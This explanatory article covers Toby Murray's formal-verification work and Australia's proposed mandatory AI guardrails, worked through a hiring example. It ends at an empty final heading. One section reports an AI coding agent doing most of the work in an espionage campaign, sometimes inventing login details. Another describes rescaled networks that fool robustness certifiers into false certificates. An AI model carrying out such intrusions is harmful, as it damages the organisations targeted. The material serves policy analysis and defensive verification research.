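# Toby Murray and Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for AI

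## Who Toby Murray is and what Australia consulted on

Toby Murray is a professor of cyber security at the University of Melbourne and director of the Defence Science Institute, which connects university researchers with defence work. Murray also comments publicly on AI and security. In 2023 and 2024 the Australian government twice asked the public how it should regulate AI. The second time, in September 2024, it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", which would place duties on organisations that build or use AI in settings where it could seriously harm people. The government has not made them law, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on existing laws instead.

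Murray has no known public position on these guardrails. The main documents in the debate are a government discussion paper from June 2023, and the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard and proposals paper, both from September 2024. Murray has no known submission or article on any of them. Murray has published commentary on AI and cyber security, but any link between it and the guardrails is an inference.

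### Murray's work

Murray studies how to build highly secure computer systems without great expense, according to Murray's July 2024 description on a University of Melbourne page. Much of this research uses formal verification, in which researchers specify mathematically what a program must do and must never do, then prove that the code meets that specification on every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs, so it can reveal bugs but can almost never show that none remain.

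The guarantee covers only the properties that the researchers wrote down, and it usually assumes that the hardware works as its makers describe. Murray has written about these limits in "Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects", which won a best-paper award in 2018, according to his University of Melbourne staff profile, *Prof Toby Murray*.

The best-known system in this line of work is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls the machine. Trustworthy Systems' *Toby Murray*, a profile from the research group behind seL4, describes Murray as the leader of the group's work on information flow, which examines whether data in one part of a system can leak into another. In 2011 Murray and colleagues published a proof that seL4 stops programs from altering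 data they have no authority to change. A 2013 proof showed that one program cannot learn another's data except through channels that the system's designer has allowed.

That second proof did not cover timing leaks. A program can sometimes guess a secret from how long the computer takes to do something, and Murray has since worked with colleagues on proving that an operating system can prevent those leaks too.

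The same mathematics can prove that a system is insecure. Murray told Catriona May, writing for the University of Melbourne, that such a proof gives less assurance than a proof of security but can be faster and simpler. The method also works piece by piece, so researchers need to re-analyse only the parts they change.

Some of Murray's recent research is about AI. The staff profile lists a 2025 paper on a formally verified "robustness certifier" for neural networks, a tool that checks whether small changes to an input could change a network's answer. It also lists a 2025 paper on whether large language models can work out what a program is supposed to do. These are technical studies, not arguments for or against a law that requires testing.

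Murray's career has stayed close to defence. After a computer science degree at the University of Adelaide, Murray worked from 2002 to 2006 at the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, which was then the government's defence research agency. Murray then completed a doctorate at Oxford and spent six years at NICTA, a national computing research centre that later became part of Data61. Startup Daily's *Toby Murray*, an author biography, gives these dates and lists Murray as director of the Defence Science Institute, though Murray's own page from July 2024 still lists the title as deputy director. Murray joined the University of Melbourne in May 2016 and shared a Eureka Prize for Outstanding Science in Safeguarding Australia in 2021.

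In November 2025 Murray declared funding from the Department of Defence and past funding from Google and Facebook. These interests are relevant to Murray's comments on AI policy because Google develops AI models and lobbied in the 2023 consultation, and a defence department is a likely user of AI. Murray's position on the guardrails can't be inferred from the declaration.

### Where Murray's name does and does not appear

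A few documents could be mistaken for statements of Murray's own views. The law firm HSF Kramer (2023), in a survey of replies to the 2023 discussion paper, describes a submission from Murray's school at the University of Melbourne and the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics. The submission called for adaptive, principles-based regulation compatible with existing Australian law. HSF Kramer names no individual authors, and the submission may not reflect the views of every professor in the school.

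Murray was one of eleven contributors to a different submission that year, *Submission in Response to the 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper* (Ahmad, Cohney and colleagues, 2023). They asked the government to fund research on threats that AI makes possible, base security practice more on evidence than on expert opinion, and write privacy protections into law. Responses to that consultation were due by 15 April 2023, about six weeks before the AI discussion paper came out.

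In September 2024, on the day the government released the proposals paper and the Voluntary Standard, the Australian Science Media Centre began gathering comments from more than two dozen experts, which appear in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Murray is not among them, but Toby Walsh is. Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales who sat on the expert group that advised the government on the proposal, and he is the "Toby" who welcomes the guardrails in Australian coverage from that week.

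Shaanan Cohney, Murray's colleague at Melbourne and co-author on some papers, also appears in the collection, as a critic. Cohney, who was not speaking for Murray, thought the guardrails were so general that companies would hire auditors to tick boxes instead of improving what they do.

### The discussion paper and the interim response

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the first consultation on 1 June 2023. Its discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, put 20 questions to the public. *Mind the Gap* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cornwalls, quotes the paper's aim as finding "potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape". According to iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI*, the department wanted views on voluntary tools and principles as well as on laws and mandatory standards. The consultation was first due to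 close on 26 July but ran until 4 August. The discussion paper had no legal force, so no company had to change anything because of it.

The department received more than 500 submissions and published 448 of them. In the sample that HSF Kramer read, most of the support was for risk-based regulation, which makes rules stricter as the possible harm grows. For example, a retailer might use one AI program to plan delivery routes and another to choose which job applicants to interview. Risk-based rules would impose duties for the hiring tool but not for the route planner, because a bad route wastes fuel, while a biased shortlist can shut people out of work, and they may never learn why.

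Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI all backed a risk-based approach, and Google wanted the rules to reflect both the severity and the likelihood of harm. But the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, argued that this approach would miss dangers specific to a particular context. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society asked who would sort systems into risk levels, since some of the parties involved have reasons to underestimate the risk. That concern is hard to dismiss, because if a company grades its own product and a low grade spares it the cost of compliance, the scheme depends on the company being honest or a regulator being willing to check.

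Respondents also disagreed about how much new law Australia needed. National Australia Bank wanted AI rules only where existing law left a gap. OpenAI suggested voluntary commitments for now, with registration and licensing for future generations of the most powerful models. The software company Atlassian expected a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, according to *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government’s Interim Response to Safe and Responsible* (Campbell, 2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that individuals had made over a fifth of the submissions and that 345 people had attended virtual town halls. The government accepted that existing regulation did not fully address the risks of AI. It said it wanted AI in high-risk settings to be safe and reliable, and low-risk uses to carry on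 "largely unimpeded".

This too was a statement of policy with no legal force. In the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, ministers undertook to develop a voluntary safety standard with industry, to look at voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and to set up an expert body to advise on further guardrails. The response reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm, yet the first measure it promised was voluntary. This is most likely because a department can publish guidance in months, while a binding law has to go through Parliament.

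### The Voluntary Standard and the proposals paper

The same department published both of the later documents on 5 September 2024. They are easy to mix up because each contains ten guardrails and the two lists nearly match.

The Voluntary AI Safety Standard took effect immediately as guidance. Its guardrails range from risk management to testing and transparency, and ignoring them is not itself illegal. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and consumer protection, apply either way. The minister's release aimed the Standard at businesses with high-risk uses, but the lawyers Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) noted in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that organisations could apply it at any level of risk. The government also presented the Standard as a way to prepare, because businesses that followed it early would have less to change if the guardrails became compulsory.

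The proposals paper was the consultation on that compulsory version. It has "mandatory" in its title, but the paper itself bound nobody. The word describes what the guardrails would become if Parliament passed a law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) asked how to define high-risk AI, including whether and how to cover general-purpose models that people can put to many different uses. It asked whether the ten guardrails were the right ones. And it offered three legal routes:

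- add the guardrails to existing laws, one field at a time;
- pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it;
- pass a new AI Act for the whole economy.

Under any of these, the duties would fall on developers and deployers. A developer designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A deployer supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, either to customers or internally. In the hiring example, the software firm that built the screening program is the developer, and the retailer that uses it to pick interviewees is the deployer. The job applicant is an end user, because the paper's definition includes people affected by a system as well as those who operate it.

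One organisation can hold both roles. If the retailer retrained the program on its own hiring records, it would have adapted the model, which would make it a developer too under the paper's wording. The distinction matters because the two parties can fix different things. The software firm knows what data went into the model, while the retailer knows whether its managers read the applications or simply accept the ranking. The department wanted to oblige whoever could best prevent a harm to act before anyone came into contact with the system, whereas much of ordinary liability law provides a remedy after the damage.

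The consultation closed on 4 October 2024 after four weeks, whereas the first had run for nine. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, complained in the Scimex collection that the short window disadvantaged civil society and favoured well-funded technology companies. The consultation received over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*, compared with more than 500 the year before. The drop is weak evidence for Noetel's complaint, because the second paper was also longer and more technical and would probably have drawn fewer replies anyway.

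Walsh had almost the opposite concern, which was how long Australia would take to put guardrails in place. Walsh said that good regulation takes time and that the European Union had started on its own AI law more than five years earlier. Cohney went further and questioned the European model itself, arguing that its risk-based approach had raised costs without yet improving safety. Cohney may be right about costs, but the criticism about safety came too early to carry much weight because the EU's AI Act was only just coming into force.

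Cyber security is a small part of the proposals paper. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed several possible harms to organisations, including unknown vulnerabilities in common business software and attacks that expose a model's training data. It also warned that AI makes malicious hacking easier for people with little skill. Murray's job involves finding software vulnerabilities and proving that software has none of a given kind. Murray's security writing is therefore relevant to the guardrails, though Murray is not known to have drawn the connection.

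## What the guardrails would require of developers and deployers

The mandatory guardrails would cover AI in high-risk uses, and general-purpose models whatever their use. Suppose the software firm behind the previous section's hiring program took a general-purpose model from an overseas company, adapted it to rank job applicants and sold the result to the retailer. Three organisations would then contribute to every ranking, and the overseas company might never have heard of the retailer.

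### Which uses count as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed principles instead of a fixed list of risky uses. An organisation would consider the risk of harm to:

- (a) a person's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations;
- (b) a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- (c) a person's legal position or reputation, or something similarly significant;
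- (d) groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

Under principle (f), it would then judge how severe and widespread the harm might be, which includes how likely it is.

One of the department's examples was a service that scans CVs and determines who is suitable for a job. It would be high-risk because it can affect people's access to work and discriminate against some groups. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk. A program that only ranks applicants is a little less clear, since a manager makes the final choice. But if 400 people apply and the manager interviews only the top ten, the other 390 are rejected on their ranking alone.

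The department preferred principles because a list of risky fields can include harmless uses and miss new risky ones. But principles make it less certain which systems the law covers. The Actuaries Institute, the professional body for actuaries, objected in *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Consultation on mandatory guardrails* (2024) that principle (f) has no threshold. Competent assessors will differ in their estimates of unlikely but severe failures, so the institute thought those estimates too unreliable to decide whether a law applies. Its chief executive, Elayne Grace, and the actuary Chris Dolman wrote in CEDA's *AI regulation in Australia* that practitioners could not yet confidently say which systems were high-risk.

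Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) favoured a list. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), in a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, kept the principles but wanted companies to be able to ask an independent authority to review their assessments. That would help a careful firm with a borderline product, but it would do little about a firm that rates its own product as low-risk and doesn't request a review.

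The Actuaries Institute also found gaps in the principles for identifying high-risk AI. A system could set a flood insurance premium that a household can't afford without clearly meeting any of the principles. Another could give attackers a new way into a company's computers and still count as low-risk, because the principles mostly concern direct effects on people and society. The institute proposed an extra principle for cyber security, privacy and data protection. The department had listed cyber attacks among AI's possible harms, so it probably left them out of the test by mistake.

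The guardrails might not apply to defence. The department proposed to treat defence and national security uses separately from civilian ones, as the United States and the EU do. Farthing and colleagues opposed a blanket exemption and wanted an independent body to decide each request for an exemption.

Even organisations with no high-risk AI would have to assess how they use AI. A writer in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, pointed out that ordinary operating systems and office software now contain AI, so almost every business could count as a deployer. Most assessments should be short, but a regulator would have a vast number to check.

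### General-purpose models

The principles work only if someone can foresee how people will use a system. The developer of a general-purpose model often can't, since the same model may rank applicants, write software and answer medical questions. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, which it defined as models that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes".

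That definition is very broad. The Actuaries Institute gave the example of a retailer's sales forecasting model, which also helps to plan promotions and restock shelves. Nobody in the industry would call it general-purpose, but it fits the wording. The institute suggested covering only models intended for other organisations to use for a wide range of purposes, possibly including high-risk ones. This would exempt the forecasting model and still cover the overseas company's model. But because this test depends on intention, a developer could forbid every high-risk purpose in its terms of use, then argue that the guardrails don't apply. The department had deliberately based its definition on what a model can do.

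The department also asked about narrower tests, such as a computation threshold (it suggested 10^25 or 10^26) or the advice of a scientific panel. The EU puts basic duties on all general-purpose models and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk".

Michael Noetel wanted Australia to look to the EU. In the Scimex collection, he argued that rules work best when they target whoever can manage the risk, usually the companies building the most advanced models. Australian businesses have little control over a model whose workings they can't see. The policy organisation Good Ancestors took a similar view in *Mandatory Guardrails*. It thought a duty to find and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at leading AI companies, but that one set of guardrails for everyone would regulate too much, too little, or both.

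Under the department's draft, developers of general-purpose models would have to address the risks of all foreseeable uses by their clients. They would also have to do adversarial testing, deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to tell the government.

Noetel's argument is strongest for dangers that come from the model itself, such as help with a cyber attack, and weaker for hiring. A biased ranking may come from the examples the software firm used to adapt the model, or from managers who accept the program's list without reading the applications, and the overseas company can see neither. Enforcement is also a problem because most of the highly capable models come from abroad.

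### The ten guardrails in the hiring example

The department drafted a division of duties between developers and deployers. Applied to the hiring program, it looks like this:

| Guardrail | Software firm (developer) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish its governance policies, staff roles and compliance strategy; document staff training | Publish its own process, including who oversees the program in use |
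| 2. Risk management | Assess the program's risks against the high-risk principles and reduce them | Follow the firm's instructions, manage the risks of its own hiring process and watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, keep records and store the data securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the program against measures that suit its purpose, then keep monitoring and refining it | Monitor the program in use for new risks |
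| 5. Human oversight | Design the program so that people can understand it and step in | Train the overseeing staff to interpret and question the rankings |
| 6. Informing people | Build in a way to label AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI helps to decide who gets an interview; label AI-generated content |
| 7. Challenges | No duty in the draft | Give applicants a way to complain or contest a result |
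| 8. Supply chain transparency | Explain the program's capabilities, limits and risks to the retailer | Report incidents and new risks to the firm |
| 9. Records | Keep technical documents on design, data, training and testing | Keep records of how it uses the program |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the program meets the guardrails before anyone uses it | Possibly arrange a new assessment if it retrains or changes the program |

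The overseas company would owe a developer's duties for the original model. The software firm is both a deployer of that model and the developer of the hiring program. The department had not decided how much a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer. Under the EU's rule, a company becomes one when it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The software firm would probably qualify on both grounds. A retailer that only typed its preferred qualifications into the program's settings would be harder to classify.

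### Whether the duties would prevent a biased ranking

Discrimination is the obvious danger in the example, and the department cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men. The Actuaries Institute assessed how far each guardrail would have prevented this kind of harm and expected "modest protection" overall. Better data would help considerably but would probably still contain traces of past discrimination. Testing would reveal many unfair results but miss subtler ones. The managers overseeing the program might share its biases, and telling applicants about the AI does little for them if they can't opt out.

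This assessment was based on expert judgement rather than an experiment, and the institute warned against reading it too negatively. The institute also assessed the guardrails mostly one at a time, although they would work together. For example, a rejected applicant's complaint carries more weight if the software firm has had to test for bias and keep results that a regulator can demand.

The institute's larger objection was to having one set of rules for every case. Its example was automatic emergency braking, which would probably count as high-risk AI. Where people can't intervene in real time, guardrail 5 calls for developers to let a person review and reverse a decision "if necessary", but nobody can reverse a crash. The institute concluded that carmakers would logically have to withdraw a feature that saves lives. That interpretation is too strict, because "if necessary" leaves some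 room for exceptions. The institute's complaint about guardrail 6 is more convincing. Companies might attach an AI notice to every insurance quote and spam filter until people stopped reading them.

The institute preferred a menu of protections, with each system subject only to those that suit its risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) reports a similar argument by Ben Brooks for tailoring duties to specific systems. The department agreed that guardrails should fit a system's risks, but it had not worked out who would choose them. A company that chooses its own duties has a reason to choose the cheapest, while a regulator would need to know each industry well to make the choice.

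The actuaries also asked why the rules should apply only to AI. If the retailer's managers ranked applicants by hand, the guardrails would not apply, even if the managers were more biased than the program. The department argued that AI needs special rules because it works at great speed and scale and is often hard to explain. A flaw in the program could affect applicants at every employer that buys it, rather than at a single shop as with a prejudiced manager.

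Paul Salmon, who studies human factors at the University of the Sunshine Coast, doubted that companies had the tools for guardrail 2. Salmon told Scimex that most current methods of risk assessment are poorly suited to AI, and that it was unclear how anyone could check that a deployer had considered the full range of risks. Salmon was commenting on the Voluntary Standard, but its risk guardrail has the same wording as the proposed mandatory one. The department pointed to international standards on AI risk management, but these mainly describe how to organise an assessment, so they only partly address Salmon's concerns. Hiring is one of the easier cases because the software firm knows to look for discrimination, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified.

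### What only the original developer knows

The software firm can test a good deal by itself, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the rankings. But it can't tell from the outside what data went into the original model, whether the overseas company obtained that data lawfully, or what the company found in its own safety tests.

Without that information, neither the firm nor the retailer could account for the original training data under guardrail 3. The records for guardrail 9 would be missing the model's early history. The conformity assessment under guardrail 10 relies on those records, so the certificate would have the same gap. Testing could also go out of date if the overseas company runs the model on its own servers, because it may be able to change the model after the software firm has finished testing. A downloaded model avoids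 this problem, though its training data may still be unknown.

The department's remedy is guardrail 8, which would require developers to describe their data sources, the design choices that affect performance, and the system's capabilities, limits and risks. Niusha Shafiabady, an information technology researcher at Australian Catholic University, thought this would be hard to implement because companies guard their data, algorithms and methods. The Actuaries Institute also expected strong resistance to revealing where training data came from. The department had allowed for this by adding that disclosures must take account of trade secrets. That answers Shafiabady's objection, but it means the overseas company could cite trade secrets to withhold the facts the software firm needs.

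Some of those facts need not be secret. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) advises developers to share relevant test results, known biases and security practices, as far as they can without exposing commercially sensitive information. A software firm could use a summary of known biases without seeing the training data.

Establishing that the data was lawful is harder. Farthing and colleagues described a 2021 case in which Australia's Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting people's images from the web for its facial recognition tool. The commissioner also held the Australian Federal Police responsible for using the tool, although the police had not built it. Farthing and colleagues wanted guardrail 3 to state that deployers must make reasonable efforts to check how a developer gathered its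 data.

They proposed a similar division for testing. A deployer could rely on the developer's results as long as it used the system as intended and did not significantly alter it. The retailer could therefore trust the software firm's tests for ranking applicants, but would need new tests if it began using the program to choose which staff to make redundant.

### Who checks, and where the Voluntary Standard differs

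A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the guardrails. The developer would need one before putting the hiring program on the market and periodically afterward. The department left open whether developers could do the assessment themselves or would need an outside auditor or a regulator to do it.

This choice matters for Shaanan Cohney's objection about box-ticking. Cohney thought companies had already treated Australia's privacy principles as boxes to tick, and that this took effort away from developing industry-specific rules that might protect people.

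Some evidence for this comes from hiring. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring independent bias audits of hiring algorithms. According to Farthing and colleagues, later studies found that companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. They concluded that the checks should be designed better, with outside auditors for most high-risk systems and regulators for the most dangerous. They also acknowledged that no Australian industry yet had mature AI auditing. Cohney's objection is therefore serious, though the guardrails are not all paperwork. Guardrail 4 calls for specific, measurable tests that a hiring program can fail, although much depends on whether the developer chooses the pass mark.

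The two lists differ mainly in their tenth guardrail, which is conformity assessment in the mandatory proposal and stakeholder engagement in the Voluntary Standard. Under the voluntary guardrail, the retailer would identify the people the program might affect, such as applicants with disabilities, and ask about their needs. The mandatory proposal encourages such engagement but doesn't make it a separate guardrail. Farthing and colleagues wanted to add it, along with a duty to plan how to retire a system safely.

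The Standard's first version focuses on deployers because most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers. It calls for them to write their expectations into contracts. The retailer could require the software firm to supply test results, report faults and agree on who monitors the program. The software firm may find it much harder to get such terms from a large overseas company. Businesses receive no certificate for following the Standard, but it calls for them to keep the records that a future conformity assessment would need.

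### Three ways to make the guardrails law

If the government adapted existing laws, it would review them one at a time and add guardrails where they were missing. For hiring, the laws reviewed would probably include anti-discrimination and workplace law. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and each regulator could fit the duties to its own field. But the department warned that many existing laws bind the organisation using AI, not the one that built it. The duties might therefore apply to a retailer that uses hiring software but not to the firm that built the software. Checks before sale would be possible only where the law already allows them, as it does for medical devices.

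A framework law would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, for every field. Its provisions would have no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. The definitions would be consistent, but the older laws would still determine who was covered, so the software firm and the overseas company might again be left out.

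A new AI Act would put duties directly on developers as well as deployers, and an independent regulator would enforce them. The regulator could be a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Where another law already gave equal or better protection, that law could take precedence. The department acknowledged that the Act could duplicate existing rules and that setting up the regulator would take time and money.

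Views on the legislative routes largely followed views on the guardrails themselves. The Australian Academy of Science backed an AI Act in its *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), as did Per Capita, which also wanted an AI commissioner. Farthing and colleagues thought either an Act or a framework law could work. The Actuaries Institute expected an Act to bring costly gaps and waste, and preferred to adapt existing laws so that each regulator could drop or strengthen a guardrail. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, wanted the government to define its goals for each sector before imposing any guardrails.

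The case for using an Act to regulate the hiring program is that no other option is designed to cover all three organisations. The actuaries' concern about uniform rules still applies, but exemptions could address part of it, as the institute suggested. It is harder to see how amending workplace law could cover an overseas model developer.

The department postponed the details of liability until it had chosen a route. Farthing and colleagues proposed that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI should be legally liable for its effects, unless they can show otherwise. A rejected applicant could then start with the retailer, without first working out which of the three organisations caused the bias.

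## What Murray has said about AI security and how it bears on the guardrails

Murray is not known to have responded to the government's papers, but has written about what software makers owe their customers and what an AI company should publish after an attack. Murray has also helped develop ways to prove that a neural network's answer is stable. Murray's work overlaps with the guardrails on testing, supply chain transparency and records, though any comparison is an inference.

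### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals, banks and airports. The update was for Falcon, a program that checks computers for signs of attack, made by the American security company CrowdStrike. Falcon is so tightly integrated with the core of Windows that the bug crashed the whole computer, again at every restart. CrowdStrike released a fix about an hour later, but the crashed computers couldn't download it, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

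In *What is CrowdStrike Falcon and what does it do?* (2024), Murray urged the makers of software like Falcon to be "incredibly careful" with automatic updates. Murray also called for "much higher standards of accountability from the makers of critical software" in *CrowdStrike crash showed us how invasive cyber security software is* (2024), but did not say whether this accountability should come from new laws, contracts or customers switching to other suppliers.

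Murray and a Melbourne colleague, Suelette Dreyfus, gave more detail in the university's magazine, Pursuit (2024). They said vendors should test updates on computers set up in many different ways, then send them to a small fraction of machines before releasing them widely. They also wanted CrowdStrike's Falcon kept slightly apart from the core of Windows, so that a bad update couldn't crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's plan to prevent a repeat left out this separation, and the plan looked insufficient to them. Customers could do little except prepare for outages, because vendors install these updates automatically and organisations find it hard to turn them off.

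In the hiring example, the retailer has about as much control over the overseas company's model as a hospital had over Falcon. Guardrail 4 would make developers test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and a staged release is one way to do both. It would work better for a crash, which is obvious within minutes, than for a model update that made the rankings slightly more biased, which might go unnoticed until thousands of people had applied. The software firm could catch the bias by repeating its tests, but only if the overseas company told it about the update.

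### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that spies had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly thirty companies and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

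Murray responded that month in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Murray objected that Anthropic had given no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the attackers' network addresses, which other organisations can look for in their own systems. Murray also doubted that the tool had worked so reliably, but still urged investment in cyber defence. Some of Murray's research uses AI for cyber defence. The University of Melbourne profile lists a 2024 contract to improve "fuzz drivers" written by language models. Fuzz drivers are small programs that feed unusual inputs to software to expose its bugs.

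The objection about indicators is strong. Without them, a company that Anthropic had not identified as a target couldn't check whether the same group had broken in. Anthropic had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and it said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. It told CyberScoop that it could not reveal everything, but gave some of its reasons for blaming China, such as the attackers' office hours and a pause during a Chinese holiday. Those details help identify the attackers but are little use for finding an intrusion.

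Guardrail 8 probably would not have helped, because it covers what developers and deployers tell each other about an AI system, and the victim of an attack may be neither. The records kept under guardrail 9 could help a regulator examine a developer's precautions, but they wouldn't show a bank what to look for on its network. Getting that information to possible victims would take a separate duty to share attack data with them, and Murray is not known to have proposed one.

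Murray's doubt about reliability had some support from Anthropic, which acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. But an unreliable tool can still be useful to an attacker. Uren (2025), in a security newsletter on the website Lawfare, saw a real gain in speed and scale for groups that care more about hacking many targets than about staying hidden. These groups can tolerate many failures if a few attempts succeed.

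AI tools have also improved greatly since Murray wrote. The independent evaluator METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and has risen fast since. METR mostly tests software work, not espionage, but there is also evidence from real attacks. Morris, in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks*, describes a Google finding that China-linked hackers now use AI agents to automate large parts of their intrusions, and that some campaigns can take less than six hours. Murray's doubt is therefore a judgement about the tools of late 2025. The objection about indicators is as strong as before, because it doesn't depend on how capable the tools are.

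Google also found hackers installing open-source models on cloud networks they had broken into, where no commercial provider could monitor them. This limits what guardrail 4 could achieve, because a developer cannot monitor a copy of its model that an attacker runs elsewhere.

### Proving that small changes can't alter an answer

Changes to an image that a person would barely notice can make a neural network misclassify it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray described a program that certifies a network's answer only if no change to the input up to a chosen size could alter that answer. They verified the program's code with Dafny, a tool for checking proofs about programs.

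They measured a change to an image by squaring the change in each pixel, adding the squares and taking the square root. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.3 would allow one pixel to change by 0.3, or nine pixels by 0.1 each.

The network gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, called weights, and every layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero. For each layer, the certifier calculates the most that the multiplication can stretch the difference between two inputs. Replacing negative numbers with zero can't stretch it any further. Multiplying these limits together gives a number *L* for each pair of labels, which is the most that the gap between their scores can change per unit of change in the image. If *ε* is the largest change allowed, the answer is safe when, for every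 rival label:

winning score − rival score > *ε* × *L*

Suppose a small network reads a handwritten digit and gives a score of 7.0 to "3", 4.6 to "8" and 2.0 to "5". Its first layer can multiply a difference between two inputs by at most 2 and its second by at most 1.5, so together they can multiply it by at most 3. The last layer can multiply it again by at most 2 for the gap between the scores for "3" and "8", and by at most 3 for the gap between "3" and "5", so *L* is 6 for the first pair and 9 for the second.

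If *ε* is 0.3, the lead over "8" can shrink by at most 1.8 and the lead over "5" by at most 2.7. The actual leads are 2.4 and 5.0, so the network's output will still be "3". If *ε* is 0.5, the lead over "8" could shrink by as much as 3.0, so the certifier would not certify the output. This doesn't prove that some altered image would change the output, because *L* is a worst case that may never occur.

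The stretching limits are easy to get wrong because the usual method approaches the true value from below, so it can stop at a number that is too small and lead to a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which never gives an answer below the true limit and gets closer to it with more rounds. They multiply a layer's grid by a copy of itself with the rows and columns swapped, then repeat this with the result. After *n* rounds, they add up the squares of all the entries and take the square root *n* + 1 times.

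A certifier can also have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found one in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues that made *L* far too small for some networks. They triggered the bug by rescaling the weights of a digit-reading network. The program then reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and safe from changes of up to 1.58, but the researchers fooled the network on 8,682 of the images it had certified as safe. They warned that someone could post a model online with a false claim of robustness, and that this program would support the claim. A conformity assessment under guardrail 10 could go wrong in the same way if the auditor relied on a faulty tool.

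### The rounding errors that the proof left out

The 2025 proof assumed that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round them. Tobler and colleagues had acknowledged this gap, and Murray tested its effects in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). In three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes far too small to matter in practice.

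Murray then altered the digit-reading network by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this would make almost no difference, but on a computer the huge values produce large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual limit. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the limit that the network read as a different digit. Similar alterations to the other two networks produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

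Murray's new method also accounts for the largest shift in the scores that rounding could cause. In the example above, the lead over "8" was 0.6 more than it needed to be. If rounding can shift that lead by at most 0.1 for the original image and 0.1 for any altered one, the answer is still safe. If it can shift the lead by 0.4 for each, the certifier does not certify the answer. The new certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, but it certified fewer answers overall.

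| Test images | Largest change allowed | Correct answers | Correct and certified, assuming exact numbers (Tobler and colleagues) | Correct and certified, allowing for rounding (Murray) | The same, after measuring the rounding (Murray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
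| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network at higher precision to measure its rounding errors instead of assuming the worst case. The computer-checked proof covers the mathematics but not the new certifier's Python code, which Murray checked against results from the 2025 version.

Murray disclosed using Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout this work, including to develop ideas and write proofs. Murray had questioned Claude Code's reliability in 2025, but using it here is consistent with those doubts. Proof-checking software rejects a faulty step whoever wrote it, and Murray personally audited the definitions and main theorem statements, which the software can't assess. In a March 2026 article for The Conversation, Murray called a PhD an apprenticeship in research and argued against letting AI take that apprenticeship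 away. The article is about how researchers learn, so it has little bearing on the duties of AI companies.

### What proof could add to the guardrails

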